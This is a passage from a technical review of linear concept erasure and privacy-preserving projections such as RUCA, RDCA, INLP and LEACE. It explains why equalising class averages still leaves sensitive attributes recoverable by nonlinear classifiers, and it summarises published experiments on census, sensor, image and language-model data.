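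Kung extends this theory to labelled classes only by analogy, replacing the known private directions with the vectors from the overall average to the class averages. But neither a class label nor a mixture of classes with different averages is normally distributed, so the variance formulas no longer measure the actual information. *A Compressive Privacy approach to Generalized Information Bottleneck and Privacy Funnel problems* proposes a criterion called differential mutual information and again obtains the optimal solutions through DCA, which responds only to differences between the class averages. The theory therefore gives a guarantee against every adversary under the normal model, but outside that model it is only a reasonable heuristic for choosing W.

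### Equal averages and unequal spreads

The simplest failure involves a single released number, R. Let S have two equally common classes, and let R be normal with mean 0 in both, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. Raw motion signals show a similar pattern. A phone's vertical acceleration averages to gravity whether its owner is standing or walking steadily, but it varies much more during a walk.

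The means are equal, so R is linearly guarded. The best classifier of any kind compares the two densities at the observed value r. The second class is more likely when

(1/3) exp(−r²/18) > exp(−r²/2)

which simplifies to r² > (9/4) ln 3, or |r| > 1.57. This rule correctly classifies 88% of the first class and 60% of the second, for an accuracy of 74%. Used as a score, |R| has an AUROC of 0.80.

A small neural network can predict the attribute in the same way, because linear guardedness survives any further linear processing but can be lost at the first nonlinear step. One of the network's hidden units might compute max(0, R), whose average is 0.40 in the first class and 1.20 in the second. The final layer is a linear predictor on such units, and because their averages differ, it can beat a constant guess by the converse half of the theorem.

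To stop every classifier, a release would need every function of R that an adversary could compute, not just each entry of R, to have the same average in every class. This is equivalent to R being independent of the class. Akbari and colleagues express the difference in terms of covariances. Their linear measure of dependence sums the squared covariances between the entries of R and those of S. It matches the privacy scatter except in how it weights the classes. HSIC sums squared covariances between nonlinear functions of R and S, and if its kernels are characteristic, it is zero only when R and S are independent.

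An equally simple theorem is unlikely for the nonlinear case. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a representation from a general nonlinear adversary, without destroying the representation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. It argues that erasing an attribute is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case the vectors could contain S in encrypted form. That seems unlikely for brain scans or sensor readings, but the possibility rules out a general method.

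An honest recipient can use a nonlinear model, just as an adversary can. He et al. note that a linear eraser's harm to useful information is limited in the same way as its protection. If the projection also removes the linear signal for Y, a nonlinear model may still recover Y from what remains, though nothing guarantees this.

### How weak evidence adds up

A threefold difference in spread is large, so suppose instead that the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, and that R consists of n independent numbers of this kind, again with mean zero in both classes. Each number alone is a weak predictor of S. The best classifier adds up the squares of all n numbers and chooses the wider class when the sum is above 1.19n.

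| Released numbers n | Accuracy of the best classifier |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 543 | 99.9% |

The sum of squares averages n in one class and 1.44n in the other, so the gap between the averages grows in proportion to n, while the random variation of the sum grows only with √n. The accuracy is therefore close to Φ(0.13√n) once n is more than a few. A linear predictor trained on a convex loss gains nothing from the columns, however many there are.

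In this model every direction has the same ratio of spreads, so the row n = K gives the adversary's accuracy after a projection to K directions. Of the two styles of release in the previous section, RUCA's five numbers would allow an accuracy of 61%, while the 543 dimensions that RDCA keeps would identify the class almost every time. Removing a single direction from an embedding with several hundred entries makes the averages equal for a two-class attribute, but has practically no effect on the evidence from the spreads.

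Devroye and colleagues show that the pattern holds for normal distributions with equal means more generally. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂ − I, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Each λ is the proportional difference in variance along one direction. The total variation distance lies between 1/100 and 3/2 times √(Σ λᵢ²), or times 1 if that root is larger than 1. With equal differences in n directions, the root grows as √n. These constants are too far apart to give useful accuracies, but their paper also contains a sharper upper bound on the distance:

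½ √(Σ [λᵢ − ln(1 + λᵢ)])

For the five numbers above, with the wider class as Σ₁, every λ is −0.31 and the bound on accuracy is 64%, close to the true 61%. A custodian who releases five numbers can estimate the two 5-by-5 covariance matrices quite well and compute the bound. With 543 dimensions, the matrices are much harder to estimate, and the bound is above 100%, which makes it uninformative. The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the released numbers are normally distributed.

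Real data can leak more or less than this mechanism suggests. Correlated evidence adds up more slowly, and exact copies of one number add nothing. An actual adversary also has to learn from examples which directions differ and by how much, whereas the classifier in the table knows both distributions. But a projection to few dimensions can still leak a lot if the spreads differ greatly in one of them. A single number with spreads of 1 and 3 leaks more than 20 numbers with spreads of 1 and 1.2, and nothing in RUCA's objective steers W away from such a direction.

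### Evidence from trained models

*LEACE* gives a reason to hope that these problems are minor for neural networks. Interpretability research has found that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, so linear methods might be enough to erase them. If an attribute only shifted the representation along some direction, making the class means equal would prevent any classifier from recovering it.

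Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) test this fairly directly in *MANCE*. They applied LEACE to middle-layer representations from 13 language models for each of three attributes: sycophancy, the gender of the person described in a biography, and whether a response is safe. For each of the 39 combinations of model and attribute, they then trained a small neural network to predict the attribute from the treated vectors. On average, its accuracy was 18.6 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common class, and it came within half a point of that baseline in only five cases. In most cases, the classes clearly differed in more than their averages.

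In the second part of the experiment, Avitan and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the two classes, found the two directions along which the variances differed most, and removed those as well. Removing just two directions from vectors with between 896 and 5,376 entries cut the network's average advantage from 18.6 points to 8.9. Removing a third brought no further reduction. Much of what this network could recover was therefore concentrated in a couple of directions rather than spread as weak signals over hundreds.

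The other directions may still have carried weak signals. The researchers fitted their probes to 7,200 examples per case, which is not many for learning small differences in variance along thousands of directions. They also ranked directions by the absolute difference in variance between the classes, while an adversary benefits from the ratio. A direction with little overall variance could therefore rank low even if the ratio was large. An adversary with far more data might do better than these figures suggest.

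The results in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) fit a build-up of weak nonlinear evidence somewhat better. Its method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the class distributions match, and the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions. But keeping fewer dimensions removes information of every kind, including differences between class averages that the method had failed to remove, so the result does not isolate that build-up.

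Results in *MANCE* also varied widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. After both removal steps, the network predicted sycophancy with 56.3% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for the constant guess. Avitan and colleagues conclude that linear erasure was already sufficient for sycophancy. The network still beat the constant guess by 14.8 percentage points for gender and 11.5 for safety.

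## How compressive-privacy projections did in published tests

Al and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of RUCA, using an RBF SVM as the adversary. Their results show how a projection that controls only averages performs against one common nonlinear classifier.

Al and colleagues used two public data sets, one of census records and one of phone sensor readings. They discarded records at random until every class of S was equally common, so chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. In each of 50 runs, they drew a random 10% of the census training records, or 25% of the sensor ones. They tuned the SVM by five-fold cross-validation and measured its accuracy on separate test records. The figures below are averages over the 50 runs.

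### Census records reduced to one number

The census data have 29 features per person, with 10,086 training records and 4,962 test records. The permitted task is to predict whether a person's income is high or low. With two classes, K = 1, so the custodian releases a single number per person. The secrets are gender and marital status, which Al and colleagues grouped into married, formerly married and never married. They applied RUCA's privacy weight p only to marital status, because DCA alone brought the accuracy of predicting gender close to chance.

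| Release | Income | Marital status (chance 33.3%) | Gender (chance 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 29 features | 86.9% | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| DCA | 86.2% | 58.4% | 52.5% |
| RUCA, p = 1 | 85.7% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| RUCA, p = 4 | 84.1% | 40.4% | 51.3% |
| RUCA, p = 16 | 83.0% | 35.9% | 51.2% |
| MDR | 81.9% | 36.6% | 54.4% |
| Principal components | 81.1% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Random projection | 81.1% | 40.2% | 53.6% |

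At p = 16, the SVM predicts either secret little better than chance, and income accuracy is only four points lower than with all the features. But that loss is probably larger than it looks, because Al and colleagues balanced the classes of S but not those of income. Principal component analysis and random projection both reach 81.1% income accuracy without using the income labels. The most likely explanation is that about 81% of the test records belong to people with low incomes, so a classifier can reach 81% by labelling every record "low". The paper does not give the actual share.

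*Utility-aware Privacy-preserving Data Releasing* (Zhuang and Chang, 2020) supports this with a later experiment that used the same census source but made high and low incomes equally common. Income predictions from one random projection were then only 58.3% accurate, and those from one principal component were 73.3% accurate.

If a constant guess is 81.1% accurate, the full data improve on it by 5.8 points, and RUCA at p = 16 keeps 1.9 of those points, about a third. By the same calculation for marital status, the adversary keeps 5% of its original advantage. At p = 4, the task keeps about half of its advantage and the adversary keeps 15%. That is still a favourable exchange, but the custodian loses much more of the task's advantage than it appears from the raw accuracies.

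The floor also distorts the score that Al and colleagues use to rank methods:

task accuracy + β × (1 − adversary's accuracy)

Here β is the weight the score gives to privacy. RUCA beats DCA once β reaches 0.073, which makes a point of privacy worth about a fourteenth of a point of income accuracy. However, income accuracy had fewer than six points to lose, while marital-status accuracy had 48. Going from DCA to RUCA at p = 1 loses 10% of those income points and removes 16% of the marital-status points, so the break-even β is about 0.6 when both are measured as shares.

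Other classifiers, including neural networks, would probably also score near chance on the secrets. With one number per record, the adversary only has to decide which intervals of a line belong to which class, and an RBF SVM with 1,000 training records can do that reasonably well.

None of these studies tests whether an adversary could recover a record from the exact value of the released number. Many census features are categories, which Al and colleagues code as zeros and ones, and a weighted sum with unrelated weights can give almost every combination of them a different total. An adversary who knows W could in principle use a total with enough decimal places to work out the record that produced it. The custodian can prevent this by rounding the released number.

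### Sensor readings with each label as the secret

The second data set, Human Activity Recognition (HAR), has the same 561 features as the phone example. Al and colleagues used readings from 21 people doing six activities. They first treated activity as the task and identity as the secret, with K = 5.

| Release | Activity | Identity (chance 4.8%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 561 features | 93.0% | 62.6% |
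| DCA | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| RUCA, p = 1 | 92.4% | 23.0% |
| RUCA, p = 1,000 | 91.0% | 20.9% |
| MDR | 89.7% | 22.5% |
| Principal components | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Random projection | 56.1% | 14.7% |

Nearly all of the protection comes from compressing 561 features to five, which DCA does without using S. Raising p from 0 to 1,000 lowers the adversary's accuracy by only three further points, and most of that drop occurs by p = 100, where accuracy is 21.2%. At such weights, the 21 people should have almost the same average in R, so the SVM was probably using other differences between them. People may differ in how much their readings vary, or in ways that cancel out across activities. For example, one person's readings might be above average when walking and below average when climbing stairs.

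When Al and colleagues swapped the roles, making identity the task and activity the secret, the secret was much easier to recover. Recognising 21 people allows K = 20, and the SVM could still identify the activity from RUCA's 20 features about 70% of the time at p = 10 and above, compared with 16.7% by chance. Its accuracy was 95.8% on the original features and 79.4% after DCA. Identity accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.0%. RUCA thus left activity easy to recover, although it had almost hidden marital status in another data set.

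The larger K and the differences in how much the signal varies between activities probably both contribute, but Al and colleagues did not separate their effects. A random projection to 20 numbers did worse than RUCA on both identity (38.5%) and activity (81.7%).

Two features of the set-up bias these estimates in opposite directions. A quarter of the training data is about 1,000 records, or 48 per person, while a company that collects readings for months would have far more. Al and colleagues also picked the test records for identity at random from the same recordings as the training records. Some test records were probably taken moments from training records, which makes a person easier to recognise than on another day.

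### A second test with the same kind of adversary

Zhuang and Chang tested DCA and MDR again, also with an RBF SVM. They made every combination of Y and S equally common and trained the adversary on different records from those used to compute W. With 30 people from HAR and K = 5, the SVM identified the person 23.6% of the time after DCA and 22.9% after MDR, about seven times the 3.3% expected by chance. Activity accuracy was 94.6% after DCA and 91.7% after MDR.

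Their census results were closer to chance, as were those of Al and colleagues. When the task was to predict income, gender accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.0% with a single number from DCA and to 58.0% with one from MDR. Income accuracy was 80.0% with DCA and 76.7% with MDR. MDR did worse on both measures even though it uses the sensitive labels and DCA doesn't. When the task was to predict gender and hide income, income accuracy was again slightly higher with MDR, at 56.0% against 53.2% with DCA.

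The third data set came from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. The task was to predict the customer's response, and the secret was marital status. There was less to hide, since the SVM predicted marital status from the original features with 45.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. DCA reduced this to 38.0% and MDR to 36.8%, but MDR lowered task accuracy from 86.4% to 71.7%, while DCA lowered it only to 84.8%.

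Zhuang and Chang also propose JUPA, an extension of RUCA that adds the within-class scatter of S to the numerator, so it favours directions along which each person's own readings vary widely. At JUPA's strongest setting on HAR, identity accuracy was 12.1% and activity accuracy was 87.5%. That identity accuracy is the lowest for any linear projection against a declared RBF SVM in these two studies, but it is still more than three times chance.

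Zhuang and Chang then add a second, nonlinear step, which moves each released vector until it resembles a randomly chosen class of S. The SVM's accuracy falls to chance or within about a point of it. However, they train the SVM on vectors that have not gone through this step, so it mostly detects the random class. The experiment does not cover an attack by the adversary in the hospital example, who knows S for some of the released records and could train on those instead.

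### Removing 18 directions and keeping 543

RDCA seems to do much better, although it discards far less. When Filipowicz and colleagues removed the 18 directions that separate the averages of 19 people in HAR, identity accuracy fell from 69.7% to 7.0% (56 of 798 correct), compared with 5.3% for guessing. Activity accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

Results were similar on CMU Faces, a set of 640 small greyscale images of 20 people in four poses, with and without sunglasses. When sunglasses were the secret, the accuracy of detecting them dropped from 86.0% to 50.5%. When pose was the secret, its accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 25.0%, which is chance. In both cases, accuracy on the permitted task fell by no more than a tenth of a point. The data set contains every combination of pose and sunglasses for each person, so the two labels are unrelated, which makes this about the easiest case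 for a data custodian.

To hide the sunglasses, the projection removed one direction from a 960-dimensional space with one dimension per pixel. Almost all of the image remains, so some classifier could probably still detect the sunglasses.

Filipowicz and colleagues report using an SVM but don't specify the kernel. If the kernel was linear, the equivalence theorem predicts their results no matter how much nonlinear information remains.

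The RUCA experiment gives another reason to doubt that 7.0% is close to the limit. At large p, RUCA's five directions lie almost entirely within the space that RDCA keeps. Someone who receives the 543 numbers and also has activity labels could therefore compute nearly the same five numbers as RUCA and train an RBF SVM on them. Al and colleagues' results suggest that this would identify the person about 20% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different groups of people from HAR, but the gap between 7% and 20% is large.

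### Why zero accuracy does not mean the digits are hidden

The third RDCA experiment used Semeion, a collection of 1,593 handwritten digits stored as 16-by-16 black-and-white images. The task was to recognise the digits 0 to 4, and the secret was which of the digits 5 to 9 an image showed. Filipowicz and colleagues compare this to a survey in which some answers about marriage would reveal a person's sexual orientation. For the sensitive label, they merged 0 to 4 into one class, "The Rest", which contains about half the images.

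Before treatment, the SVM recognised each sensitive digit 82% to 90% of the time. Afterwards it recognised none of them and classified 99.86% of "The Rest" correctly. When the two groups' roles were swapped, its accuracy was at most 0.02% on the sensitive digits and 100% on the large class.

This results from giving the same answer almost every time. A classifier that always answers "The Rest" gets every sensitive digit wrong and is still right about half the time overall. Filipowicz and colleagues explain the zeros the same way but consider the outcome good for privacy.

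An adversary can learn a lot from a release even when such a classifier scores zero on it. Suppose that, given the release R, an image has a 40% probability of being a 7 and a 60% probability of belonging to "The Rest". The classifier answers "The Rest", although the release has quadrupled the probability of a 7 from its base rate of 10%. If this happens for every 7, the classifier's accuracy on 7s is zero.

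The adversary can also avoid the large class by first using the permitted classifier to pick out images of the digits 5 to 9, which it still recognises as a group with 92.5% accuracy. The adversary can then train a second classifier to tell those five digits apart. A linear SVM would still fail at this, but an RBF SVM might succeed. The published results do not include this test.

The protection also lowered accuracy on the digits that recipients should recognise, by 7.5 points on average. In the swapped experiment, accuracy on the digit 9 fell from 88.3% to 64.9%.

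### Kernel versions

Several papers from the same group make the projection nonlinear. Kernel DCA replaces each record with its similarities to the training records, measured by a kernel such as the RBF, and then applies DCA. *A compressive multi-kernel method for privacy-preserving machine learning* (2017) does this with three or four kernels, keeps five directions from each and combines the results.

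On the HAR data set with 20 people, accuracy at identifying the person was between 5.0% and 7.0%, where chance is 5%, and the best accuracy at recognizing the activity was 91.4%. The paper's second data set, MHEALTH, has ten people and 23 sensor features per record. Identity accuracy on MHEALTH ranged from 10.2% to 16.0%, where chance is 10%, and activity accuracy reached 87.3%.

The adversary in this study knows the whole procedure and has the training data with both sets of labels, but its classifier is weak. The SVM uses the released kernel matrix directly. Because that matrix consists of inner products between the released vectors, the SVM is a linear classifier on those vectors, whatever nonlinear steps came before the release. Six of the HAR results for identity are exactly 5.00%, the score of a classifier that predicts the same person every time.

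One entry allows a direct comparison with the other studies. When the method uses a single linear kernel, it amounts to ordinary DCA with five released numbers. The SVM then recognised the activity 51.0% of the time and the person 5.2% of the time, far below what RBF SVMs achieved on the same kind of release:

| Release from HAR | People | Adversary | Activity | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
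| DCA, 5 numbers | 20 | linear in R | 51.0% | 5.2% |
| Four kernels, up to 20 numbers | 20 | linear in R | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| RDCA, 543 numbers | 19 | SVM, kernel not stated | 92.5% | 7.0% |
| DCA, 5 numbers | 21 | RBF SVM | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| RUCA (p = 1,000), 5 numbers | 21 | RBF SVM | 91.0% | 20.9% |
| DCA, 5 numbers | 30 | RBF SVM | 94.6% | 23.6% |

Every classifier in the table reported as an RBF SVM identifies people at four or more times the chance rate, while all the results near chance come from classifiers that are linear or whose type is not reported. The tests used different groups of people and different settings, so these results don't isolate the effect of the classifier. Poor tuning may also explain part of the difference, since even a linear classifier should exceed 51% on directions chosen to separate the activities.

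*Data privacy protection by kernel subspace projection and generalized eigenvalue decomposition* (Diamantaras and Kung, 2016) combined MDR with kernels and reports that this reduced user recognition on HAR by 89% and activity recognition by 7.8%. If the 89% is a relative reduction from about 63%, the accuracy in Al and colleagues' test, about 7% would remain. In a 2018 conference poster, *Multi-Kernel, Deep Neural Network and Hybrid Models for Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, Al, Chanyaswad and Kung passed the outputs of several kernel projections through a neural network with a narrow layer. They concluded that such compression can remove private information effectively. The network in that design helps produce the released data rather than attack it.

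### A test that includes a neural network

Al, Yagli and Kung (2020) tested DUCA against the broadest set of adversaries. DUCA is a close relative of RUCA that subtracts the privacy scatter from the task scatter instead of adding it to the denominator. They trained a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, a random forest of 250 trees and a neural network with one hidden layer on the released vectors, and took the highest accuracy among the four as the adversary's result. This appears to be the only published test of these discriminant projections against a neural network. Nobody appears to have repeated the RUCA, RDCA or multi-kernel experiments against as broad a set of adversaries.

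Al, Yagli and Kung used all 30 people in HAR and released 50 numbers per record, ten times as many as in the earlier tests where activity was the task. For MHEALTH, they reduced 23 features to ten. On both datasets, the task was to recognize the activity and the secret was the person's identity. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

They judge that DUCA does a "relatively poor job" of hiding identity because it is sensitive only to linear correlations. Raising the privacy weight helped only until the linear correlations between R and S were gone, as one would expect from the equivalence theorem.

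Al, Yagli and Kung kept the projection linear but replaced the privacy scatter with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of R between classes. On HAR, this gave a much better trade-off between recognizing activity and hiding identity, so part of DUCA's failure there came from how it chose W rather than from the limits of linear projection. On MHEALTH, the improvement was very small. They point out that a projection from 23 features to ten leaves far less freedom in choosing directions than one from 561 to 50.

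## Removing an attribute from learned representations with a linear map

The compressed releases in these tests discard most of what the permitted task does not need. RUCA's five numbers are useful for little besides activity recognition, which is the main reason they protect S. Concept erasure is meant for the vectors that large networks compute for texts and images, which people reuse in many tasks, including ones the custodian has not anticipated. The custodian therefore removes as few directions as possible while stopping linear classifiers from predicting S. RDCA already took this approach, and both methods have the drawback of leaving hundreds of dimensions that a nonlinear classifier can use.

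### Finding the directions with classifiers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The custodian trains a linear classifier to predict S, removes the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. The custodian repeats this until no new classifier predicts S better than guessing. For a yes-or-no attribute, each round removes one dimension.

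INLP often needs many rounds because the direction a classifier uses generally differs from the direction between the class averages. *LEACE* gives an example with four data points. Let X₁ and S be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let X₂ = X₁ + S. The best linear classifier computes X₂ − X₁, which equals S exactly. INLP removes this direction and keeps X₁ + X₂, which equals 2X₁ + S. This averages 1 when S = 1 and −1 when S = −1, so a second classifier still beats guessing. The second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing. Yet X₁ is unrelated to S, and the custodian could have kept it by removing X₂ instead.

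Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the embeddings of 7,500 male-associated and 7,500 female-associated words. After 35 rounds, a linear SVM's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. That is not far below the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg found after removing a single direction, although the words and classifiers differed.

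R-LACE, a later method, replaces the rounds with a minimax game:

max over W, min over θ: loss(θ; WᵀX, S)

Here θ ranges over logistic regressions that predict S, and W over orthogonal projections that remove a fixed number of directions. This is Hamm's minimax filter without the honest recipient. R-LACE searches for W by gradient steps, except in special cases. In the *LEACE* experiments, R-LACE came close to hiding gender from logistic regression, but it took about a hundred times as long as computing a projection directly.

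### Removing the difference between averages

The equal-means theorem makes the search unnecessary, because the custodian can compute the differences between the class averages and erase them.

For two classes, mean projection subtracts the component of X along d, the difference between the class means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) handles any number of classes. It computes the covariances between the entries of X and the class indicators, then removes the directions these covariances span. With k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions, and SAL guarantees linear guardedness only if the custodian removes them all. With two classes, SAL is the same as mean projection. On the four points, both methods keep X₁ and set X₂ to zero.

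In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. A single mean projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours than INLP did. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias, because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover the attribute.

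Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) warn in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that a few outliers can shift a class average enough to point the projection in the wrong direction.

### LEACE step by step

The theorem fixes which directions the map must erase, but it leaves open what the map puts in their place. Mean projection puts in zero. LEACE uses the correlations within X to fill in a better value, in three steps:

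1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean μ and multiply by C^(−1/2), where C is now the covariance matrix of X. The new entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. **Project.** Find the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with S, and remove them with an orthogonal projection.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by C^(1/2) and add μ back.

For the four points, the steps give:

| X | S | Whitened | Projected | R |
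| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

The whitened points form a square, and the projection merges each pair that differs only in S. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, the best guess at X₂ that is uncorrelated with S. The mean squared distance between R and X is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

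When S has two classes and C has an inverse, the three steps reduce to one formula:

R = X − d · [dᵀC⁻¹(X − μ)] / [dᵀC⁻¹d]

The bracketed terms measure how strongly the best linear predictor of S responds to the record, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of d. This map changes X the least on average among all linear maps with a constant shift that make the class averages equal. *LEACE* proves that the same map is optimal for every weighted squared distance, so the custodian doesn't have to decide which entries matter most.

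Fitting LEACE requires only means and covariances, which take one pass over the data to compute. This step uses the value of S for each fitting record, but the fitted map can then be applied to later records without knowing theirs. The class averages of those later records will differ slightly. He and colleagues show that the squared difference, in whitened coordinates, grows with the number of dimensions and is inversely proportional to the number of fitting records.

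A variant called Oracle LEACE uses the true value of S for every record. It subtracts the average of the record's class and adds the overall average, which changes X even less than ordinary LEACE does. However, releasing the edited data can expose S. Suppose one entry of X is a whole-number count that averages 2.3 in one class and 1.9 in the other, and the classes are equally common. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.2 from every count in the first class and adds 0.2 to every count in the second. A count of 3 becomes 2.8 or 3.2, and the decimals reveal S for every record. Ordinary LEACE applies the same map to every record, so it does not create this leak.

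### SPLINCE and the limits of a better projection

When S is associated with the task label Y, the direction d usually carries some information about Y, which LEACE also removes. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which makes the class averages of S equal while keeping the covariance with Y exactly the same in R as in X. This is possible unless the class averages of S differ along the same direction as those of Y.

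For a two-class S and Y, both methods have the form

R = X − d · [v·(X − μ)], with v·d = 1

and differ in the choice of v. LEACE takes the v that changes X least. SPLINCE also requires v to be perpendicular to the difference between the task averages, so that the subtraction leaves this difference alone.

In the worked example for RUCA, the class averages are ±(0.5, 0) for Y and ±(0.3, 0.4) for S. LEACE moves the positive task average from (0.5, 0) to (0.32, −0.24), while SPLINCE releases (X₁ − 0.75X₂, 0) and leaves it at (0.5, 0). If the recipient had earlier trained a classifier that reads only the first entry, the gap between task classes in that entry would be unchanged under SPLINCE but would shrink to 64% of its original size under LEACE.

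But both releases contain the same single number, 0.8X₁ − 0.6X₂, except that SPLINCE multiplies it by 1.25. The two task averages are 0.80 standard deviations apart in both, so a recipient who trains a new classifier gains nothing from SPLINCE unless training penalises large coefficients.

When two projections erase the same directions, anyone who has the projected data released from one can compute the other release by matrix multiplication. The second release differs from the original data X only along the erased directions, so applying the first projection to it gives the first release, and the reverse also holds. Holstege and colleagues proved that linear models retrained without regularisation therefore make identical predictions on the two releases.

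The same reasoning applies to nonlinear adversaries. Mean projection, SAL with all its directions, LEACE, SPLINCE and RDCA without the extra ridge all erase exactly the differences between the class averages of S. They release the same information about S, so a custodian cannot make R safer against a neural network by switching between them. The choice does matter when R is passed to a fixed model, such as an existing classifier or the later layers of a network.

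### Gender in biographies

The main fairness test in *LEACE* shows how much erasing an attribute depends on whether the classifier is fixed. The test used short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. BERT, a language model, turned each biography into a vector. After LEACE removed one direction from these vectors, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance.

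The measure of bias was the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions.

| Vectors and profession classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
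| LEACE, classifier unchanged | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the old classifier, LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

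LEACE made the average vector for all women equal to the average for all men. But the gap is measured between women and men within each profession, where the averages can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use any remaining differences. A custodian who releases vectors for others to train on should expect results like those in the third row.

### When the reader is the rest of a network

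One can also edit the vectors inside a running network, whose later layers then process the edited vectors. A language model passes each word's vector through dozens of blocks, and erasing an attribute at one block does not prevent it from reappearing in the next. Nonlinear steps can turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages, as the unit max(0, R) did in the earlier example, and a linear classifier can then predict S again.

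*LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at the input of every block. An edit at one block changes the vectors that reach the next, so the procedure works through the blocks in order. It fits and applies LEACE at the first block, runs the edited vectors forward, fits a new eraser at the second block, and so on.

The 2023 tests removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from two families of language models. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. One control removed the same number of random directions instead. The last column shows the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

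| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes the large increases as strong evidence that these models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. The random control rules out the number of directions removed as the explanation. But Pythia 12B did worse after scrubbing than a predictor that ignores context, and losing part of speech alone should not do that much damage. The edits probably also produced vectors unlike those the later layers received in training. At some layers of some models, LEACE made the vectors grow without limit. The researchers stopped this by mixing its matrix with SAL's, which cannot lengthen a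 vector.

Scrubbing also does not guarantee that the model stops using the attribute. The vectors that enter a block are linearly guarded, but the block computes nonlinear functions of them, so it can detect S from a difference in spread and use it to choose the next word. The eraser at the next block removes any resulting difference in averages, but only after the earlier block has used S. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with scrubbing in place would learn to store attributes nonlinearly.

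### Labels that bring the attribute back

Even a classifier that most people would call linear can undo linear guardedness. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask whether a classifier trained to predict Y from guarded vectors can reveal S through its predicted labels alone. Their classifiers are log-linear, meaning logistic regression for two classes and softmax for more. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities.

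They measure leakage as how much the best log-linear predictor of S reduces log loss compared with a constant guess. Vectors are ε-guarded if this reduction is below ε. They prove that when S and Y are both binary, labels predicted from ε-guarded vectors also leak less than ε.

The proof is restricted to predictors that assign probability δ on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − δ on the other. The predicted label depends only on which side of a boundary R lies, so a predictor that guesses S from the label also depends only on that side. It is therefore equivalent to a predictor from the same family applied directly to R. If the labels leaked more than ε about S, this predictor would recover more than ε from R, contradicting the assumption that R is ε-guarded.

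Ordinary logistic regression is not in this family. In the earlier example, the single released number was linearly guarded, but its sign matched S for 90% of records. A binary classifier that labels records by that sign therefore produces labels that match S equally often. LEACE alone does not give a custodian the protection of this theorem.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove a second bound that uses accuracy. If both classes of S are equally common and no linear classifier predicts S with accuracy above 50% plus ε, then the share of records that a binary linear classifier labels positive differs between the classes by at most 2ε. If the shares differed by more, the classifier's labels would themselves predict S with accuracy above 50% plus ε. For example, if the best linear classifier of S were 52% accurate, the shares could differ by at most four percentage points.

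With more than two labels, the protection fails. Put four clusters of records at the corners of a square, with S = 1 in the clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and S = 0 in those around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both classes of S have their average at the centre, so a suitable placement is linearly guarded. Now give a softmax classifier these four weight vectors:

θ₁ = α(1, 1), θ₂ = α(−1, 1), θ₃ = α(−1, −1), θ₄ = α(1, −1)

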